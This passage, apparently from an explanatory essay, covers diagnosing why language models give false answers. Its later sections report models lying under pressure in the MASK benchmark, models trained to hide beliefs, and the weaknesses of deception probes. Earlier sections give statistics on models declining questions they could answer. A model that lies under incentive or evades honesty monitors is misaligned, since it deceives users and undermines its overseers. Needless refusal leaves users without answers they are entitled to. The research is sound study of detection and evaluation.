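Supplying any text can also disrupt recall. Jeripity Venkata's *Interplay of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2024) found that in over 60% of cases, models disregarded answers they had stored when a passage came first, even if the passage was irrelevant. If removing an article corrects an answer, the overseer should try an unrelated article of similar length before concluding that the model misread the original.

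A model may also miss a sentence because the document is long. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates these possibilities by asking the same questions with no text, the full text, passages chosen by a search tool, and only the passages that contain the answer. If $S$ is the model's average score in each condition, the share of the possible benefit that it gets from condition $c$ is

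$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{relevant}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.2 with no text, 0.8 with only the relevant passages and 0.5 with the full document. Then $R_c$ is 0.5, because the full document improves the model's score by half as much as the relevant passages alone do. If a model scores well with the full document but poorly in the search condition, this suggests that the search tool left something out.

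Xia tested five open models. On artificial documents, the models used the same evidence less when it was buried in a long text. But on questions that required combining several passages, they did better with the full text than with the search results. The measure applies to groups of questions and fails when the relevant passages don't improve the score. For a single wrong answer, the overseer can still run the same four conditions and compare the answers.

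### Separate measures in system cards

Some developers now report errors of memory separately from errors about the input. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, has separate sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, describes factual and input hallucinations as distinct failures. Making up the name of a company's chair is a factual hallucination, while summarising a file the user forgot to attach is an input hallucination, much like when models in FaithQA invented a missing article.

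A single hallucination rate can hide the difference between factual errors and errors about the input, which can move in opposite directions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it had no outside sources. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. But it hallucinated about its inputs less often than Mythos 5 did.

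That comparison doesn't cover Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The categories also don't identify the cause of individual errors, because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a factual hallucination even if the model confused two companies.

### Which reading did the model adopt?

The probes for ambiguity and false premises detect a risky question, but not how the model interpreted it. If "the company" could mean a paint manufacturer or a shipping firm, an ambiguity probe might flag the question without indicating which firm the model's answer is about. It would also flag the question when the answer is about the right firm. FaithQA comes closer to identifying a misreading, because a condition that the response fails to meet shows where it departs from the request, but the failure could still be due to a gap in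 the model's knowledge.

An overseer has three ways to look for the reading the model adopted. None of the experiments above tested them on misreadings whose content was already known, so their error rates are uncertain.

After the model names E, the overseer can ask it to restate which company it meant. If it replies "the shipping firm" and a record confirms that E chairs that firm, a misreading is very likely. The reply "the paint manufacturer" is harder to interpret, because the model may have confused the two companies while answering and then given the expected reply, just as written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. GPT-4o's response about Magellan shows that a model can state the relevant fact and still break the condition.

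Asking for the restatement before the answer helps prevent errors but is less useful for diagnosing one that has already happened. Writing "the paint manufacturer" first may lead the model to recall the right chair, in which case it won't repeat the original mistake.

**Supplying a clarified question.** The overseer can ask about each firm by its full description and see which version reproduces the original answer. If $y$ is that answer, $x_r$ is the question clarified to mean reading $r$, and $w_r$ is how likely that reading seemed beforehand, then

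$$P(r \mid y) = \frac{w_r\,P(y \mid x_r)}{\sum_{r'} w_{r'}\,P(y \mid x_{r'})}$$

Suppose the model names E 90% of the time when asked about the shipping firm and 2% of the time when asked about the paint manufacturer. If both readings seemed equally likely at first and the model answers the vague question with E, the chance that it took the question to be about the shipping firm is $0.90/0.92$, or about 98%. This assumes the model answers the vague question as it would answer a clarified version with the reading it adopted.

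The calculation doesn't help if both readings lead to the same answer, and it works only for readings the overseer has thought of. Adding words to the question can also improve recall without changing how the model reads it. To check for this, the overseer can add a detail that applies to both firms, such as the city where they are based. If that alone changes the answer from E to B, the model may not have originally confused the two firms. Clarifying the question is still the most practical of the three methods for someone without access to hidden states, because it tests the model's behaviour instead of relying on its account of itself.

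**Decoding the subject from hidden states.** A researcher could translate the hidden state at the end of the company's name into words, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". If a paint manufacturer's name produced words about ships and ports, that would suggest the model had confused the two firms before it began to recall the chair. However, the hidden state might contain information about both firms, and the model might not use all of it.

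Copying hidden states between questions, as Elbadry and colleagues did with years, would be a stronger test. A researcher could take the state at the company's name from a question that clearly concerns the paint manufacturer and insert it into the original question. If the answer changes from E to B, the error probably arose in how the model represented the company. If it doesn't, the error may have arisen elsewhere, or the researcher may have copied the wrong layer.

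Researchers could measure how well these methods work by using earlier discussion to set the model's reading of a question. One conversation could discuss the shipping firm and another the paint manufacturer, and both could end with "Who chairs the company?" Because the firms have different chairs, the answer would help confirm which reading the model adopted. Researchers could then apply each method to the final question and answer, leaving out the earlier discussion. The results might not fully apply to accidental misreadings, but they would give the first estimate of how often each method picks the wrong reading.

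## Choosing a response once the cause is known

Knowing the cause of a false answer is useful mainly because it helps an overseer decide which other answers to check. If a model names B as a company's current chair because its training data ended before C took over, its answers about any other post that has changed hands since then are also suspect. If it names E because it confused the company with a shipping firm, its other answers in that conversation may be about the wrong firm, but its answers about other companies may be fine.

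The cause also affects how many resources the fix takes. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, sort causes by whether they come from the model, the data or the context, and propose choosing fixes to match. They argue that retraining a model to correct an outdated answer is wasteful when the model could look up the current one.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

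| Cause | Remedy | How a different remedy can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Look the fact up | Rewording the question many times may produce a lucky guess |
| Stale answer | Look the fact up in a dated source | Asking again gives B every time, which makes B look reliable |
| Recall failure | Reword the question or turn on thinking | Training the model to decline may suppress an answer it has stored |
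| Misreading | Ask what the user means | A search about the wrong company finds a page that supports E |
| Confabulation | Have the model say it doesn't know | Asking for more detail may produce more inventions |

Missing knowledge often leads to confabulation, and then both remedies apply. Declining to answer prevents the false claim, but the user still needs someone to look up the chair.

Looking the fact up is the most widely useful remedy, since it can also correct a recall failure. It is least reliable for misreadings, because the model often writes its own search query. A model that takes "the company" to mean the shipping firm will search for that firm and find E's name on its website. The false answer then comes with a real citation, so the user is less likely to question it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that a model has to understand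 the context and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A web search can't determine which kind the user meant. Search may not help with errors in processing the input either. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

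Rewording the question corrects far more errors when the model has stored the answer than when it hasn't. A clarifying question takes some of the user's time, so it is worth asking only when the possible readings lead to different answers.

### What declining to answer costs

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Declining can therefore prevent many false answers without reducing the number of correct ones. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and declining that often makes a model much less useful. *KGHaluBench* proposes that a model that declines should direct the user to where the answer can be found. In the company example, it could state that its information ends in 2023 and suggest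 the company's latest annual report.

A model can also decline questions it could have answered. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it was supposed to decline, but also 36% of those it was supposed to answer. Some of those refusals may have been right, since a question can have a well-documented answer that the model never stored.

A fairer test gives one model the same questions with and without encouragement to decline. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) did this with multiple-choice questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Half the questions had no correct option apart from "I don't know / none of the above". GPT-4 Turbo chose that option on 32.8% of those questions without a strongly worded warning against wrong answers, and on 62.2% with it. On the other half, the warning reduced its accuracy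 from 48.0% to 38.4%.

The warning therefore reduced GPT-4 Turbo's correct answers by about a fifth. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because a model choosing at random among the four other options would be right a quarter of the time. The rest were presumably facts it had stored. Training can have the same effect. After Llama 3 8B learned to decline questions it had got wrong, it also declined more than a quarter of those it had got right.

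### Why models guess

Declining is often the right response, but models rarely do it. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons. First, a model that learns from text alone will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect it to give a false answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Second, later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual way of grading models discourages this.

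Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a model that picks one of ten plausible executives as the company's chair earns 0.1 points on average.

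Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that this incentive to guess affects the model's behaviour when developers also use benchmark scores as the reward in training.

Their proposed fix is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats declining when

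$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

The penalty is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a 75% target, the model that picks one of ten executives would lose 2.6 points on average, so it would do better to decline.

Penalties can discourage only guesses that a model has some reason to doubt. They wouldn't stop an outdated answer that the model gives with 98% confidence, which is above all three targets. They also don't help the model recall a fact or understand a question. The argument explains why a model that lacks an answer makes one up, which is one of several causes of false answers.

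### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that Jackson and colleagues introduced in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and instructs models to answer only if they are confident. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones, $p$ partly correct ones and $a$ refusals, the score is

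$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, tying for the highest accuracy, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest and scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but declined more often, and it came first with a score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

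Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard called *All evaluations*. A 2026 version ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44. A later version lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

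A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that probably declined most of the questions. The scoring also sets the same confidence threshold for every use. Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above 50%, which may suit a trivia app but not a hospital.

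### Starting with the cheapest tests

Once an overseer knows that an answer is false, the tests from earlier can be combined into a procedure that starts with the cheapest and stops when the result is enough to choose a remedy:

1. Restate. Ask the model which company, post and date it took the question to be about. If it describes the wrong one, clarify the question and ask again.
2. Re-ask. Put the question in about ten neutral wordings that allow "I don't know", then try again with thinking turned on. If the correct answer comes up more often than guessing would explain, treat the error as a recall failure.
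3. Check dates. Compare the wrong answer with a dated list of past holders and with the model's training cutoff.
4. Read internals. If the cause is still unclear and the model's weights are available, check whether the company's name looks familiar to the model, and use a probe to compare the possible answers.

The table applies the first three steps to a paint manufacturer that B chaired from 2021 to 2024 and C has chaired since. The model's training cutoff is in 2023.

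| False answer | Restate | Re-ask | Check dates | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | The shipping firm | Not needed | Not needed | Clarify the question |
| A, for 2022 | The paint manufacturer in 2022 | B in four of ten replies | Not needed | Reword the question or turn on thinking |
| B | The paint manufacturer today | B every time | B left after the cutoff | Look up the current chair |
| D | The paint manufacturer today | D, F and G | None of them ever held the post | Have the model decline, and look up the chair |

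Fixing one cause can reveal another. When the overseer explains that the question is about the paint manufacturer, the model stops naming E but may well name B, because it never stored C. The overseer then has to run the procedure again on the new answer.

A correct restatement doesn't rule out a misreading, so if the later steps don't explain the error, the overseer should go back and ask about each firm by its full description. The overseer can also change the order of the steps. If the list of past chairs is already available, checking it takes less time than collecting twenty replies.

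Internal signals rarely change how an overseer responds to a single answer. If the model names D every time, it may have learned D's name from a misprinted directory or settled on one invented name, and a familiarity signal might help distinguish the two. Either way, the overseer has to find the chair's name in a reliable source. Internal signals are more useful for sorting thousands of unchecked answers, since a probe needs no further replies from the model.

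There is reason to rely on tests instead of showing a model the false answer and asking what went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify why AI agents had failed at tasks with many steps. GPT-5.1 did best, with an accuracy of 18%, though explaining one wrong answer should be easier than explaining a long chain of actions.

### How often a diagnosis would be right

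Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about many of the answers it flags. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 1,000 false answers are stale, and a detector flags 80% of the stale answers and 15% of the others. It flags 160 stale answers and 120 others, so its diagnosis is right for 57% of those 280 answers.

If a share $r$ of the answers are stale, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the stale answers and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

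$$\frac{r s}{r s + (1-r) f}$$

The same detector can look much better or worse depending on how common stale answers are.

| Stale answers per 1,000 false ones | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | about 143 | 22% |
| 200 | 160 | 120 | 57% |
| 500 | 400 | 75 | 84% |

An overseer who doesn't yet know which answers are false faces a harder problem. If 200 of 10,000 answers are stale and the detector wrongly flags 15% of the other 9,800, only about one flag in ten is correct.

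The harm from wrong flags depends on the remedy. The 120 answers in the middle row would each trigger a search, which is also the right response to missing knowledge and usually does no harm to a recall failure. If a tenth of the answers that aren't stale are misreadings, searching could make things worse for only about 12 of the 120. If the overseer instead trained the model to decline similar questions after each flag, every flag on a recall failure could suppress a fact the model has stored.

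A second test can make the diagnosis more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 128 stale answers and 18 others would fail both tests, and 88% of the diagnoses would be right. Two signals from the same model's hidden states are unlikely to be independent, so a dated list of past chairs is a better second test because it contains different information.

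### Detecting a problem doesn't fix it

A model may answer an unanswerable question even when its hidden states can be used to detect that the question has no answer. In a 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds). But the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what the probe detected.

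The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the questions came from SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are easy to recognise from their wording. Many are also philosophical or speculative, so a model can discuss them without saying anything false. The model may have been right to decline some answerable questions, if it had never stored the answers.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to use such internal information to correct a model's errors. They gave two models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards (45%), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

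They then tested four ways of changing the models' internal states. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to let researchers adjust medical concepts inside it, and the other three used Qwen. The table shows each method's best result at the strengths tested.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting medical concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
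| Activating sparse autoencoder latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the hidden state at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Steering along a "truthfulness" direction | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Adjusting randomly chosen concepts in Steerling corrected 26 missed hazards, more than adjusting the relevant ones. Steering along the truthfulness direction worked best, but only at ten times the standard strength. At the standard strength, it corrected five errors and caused five new ones. The researchers also seem to have calculated this direction from the cases they tested it on, which could make it look more effective than it is.

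Basu and colleagues overstate the gap between what the model knows and what it does when they describe it as the difference between 98% and 45%. The 98% is an AUROC and the 45% is a detection rate, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The 45% is also too low. It came from an automatic check for certain keywords in Qwen's replies, and a better version of the check raised the share of recognised hazards to 73%.

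The 98% may be too high as a measure of medical knowledge. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patient records. A probe that recognised only which cases doctors had written would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{132}{144} - \frac{68}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The failed corrections don't depend on the size of the gap, though. Even the best method left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This also suits false answers. If a probe indicates that B may be out of date, the overseer should look up the chair instead of trying to steer the model towards C.

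### Ruling out a lie

A false answer could also be a lie, unlike the honest mistakes discussed so far. Suppose a model correctly names B when asked who chaired the company in 2022, but names D when the prompt explains that a client will sign a contract only if D was in charge. The second answer would be counted as an error in the re-asking tests, on a question the model can answer, whether or not it was a lie.

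A neutral question would produce the right answer whether the model had failed to recall it or had lied, but the overseer still needs to know which happened. The overseer can respond to a recall failure by keeping the better wording and carrying on. If the model lied, the overseer also has to consider whether it lied in other answers it gave under similar pressure, and whether it would explain itself honestly.

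Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. By "belief" they mean an answer the model gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that earlier honesty benchmarks often confused a lack of knowledge with deception. MASK avoids this by comparing a statement with the model's belief instead of with the truth:

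1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers three neutral questions about the same fact. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions provide a further check.
3. A second model works out which answer each reply supports.
4. If the neutral answers agree with each other but contradict the answer given under pressure, the benchmark counts a lie. If they are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and can't be lying.

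Applied to the question of who chairs the company today, with C as the correct answer, the method would give these results:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | D | Lie |
| B, B, B | B | Honest but inaccurate |
| D, D, D | D | Honest but inaccurate |
| D, F, G | D | No belief |
| B, B, B | Avoids naming anyone | Evasive, not a lie |

Under this test, a stale answer or a learned falsehood counts as honest, and a confabulation that changes from run to run counts as a sign that the model has no belief. A stable confabulation would look like a belief, because the test can't show where an answer came from.

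The benchmark has 1,500 examples, and Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are all well out of date, so the rates describe early 2025. The automatic results agreed with human labels only 86% of the time.

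Some of the answers counted as lies may have been ordinary errors. The re-asking experiments showed that even mild changes to a prompt can make a model give wrong answers to some questions it knows, even when it has no incentive to lie. MASK's lying rates are much higher than the error rates in those experiments, so such errors probably explain only a small part of them, but they could easily explain a single false answer.

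An overseer can test for this by changing which answer the client wants. If the model names D when the client wants D, F when the client wants F, and B when the client has no preference, the incentive is determining its answer. An error caused by failed recall shouldn't depend on what the client wants. The prompt mustn't present D's appointment as new information, since the model might then sincerely believe it. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts for this reason.

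### What deception probes add

Pressure tests can miss a lie if the overseer doesn't know what would tempt the model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of lying in the model's hidden states. The text alone can't show whether an "I don't know" is false, and an overseer who encourages a model to decline needs to know this.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that they knew them. In Llama 3.3 70B, 78 false denials and 112 honest ones consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

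To separate lies from identically worded honest denials, the researchers took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and subtracted the average hidden state for the unanswerable questions from the average for the known ones. The resulting direction separated lies from honest denials in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It might partly detect the type of question, because a classifier using only the text could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

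They also tested directions based on models playing honest and deceptive characters. On denials of knowledge, these directions mostly responded to the wording, so they were as likely to flag an honest "I do not know" as a false one. When the researchers set each of six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If one answer in a hundred were a lie, only about a third of the flagged answers would be lies, even at that 47% rate.

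Probes can also score an answer as more honest because it follows instructions, as von Klinski and colleagues showed with eight existing types of probe. In one test, the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke that instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes scored the wrong answers as more honest, and the remaining probe gave reversed results on another test.

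This is a serious weakness for diagnosing lies under pressure, because a model that names D to please the client is also obeying the prompt. The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers, so that obeying the prompt no longer correlated with telling the truth. When models played characters such as flat-earthers, the new probe separated their true statements from their false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even when both statements followed the same prompt. The researchers expect other misleading cues to remain.

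Detectors do worse on models that learned to lie during training. Cooney trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and kept only the responses whose written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Three detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on models prompted to lie, but 50% to 65% on the trained models, where guessing would score 50%.

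A second model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the lie. Cooney also found a calibration error in an influential 2025 probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers, but the corrected figure was 73%.

Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help in an audit alongside other tools. If a probe flags the answer D, the overseer has a reason to run the pressure test with different incentives, but the overseer can't assume that an unflagged answer was an honest mistake.
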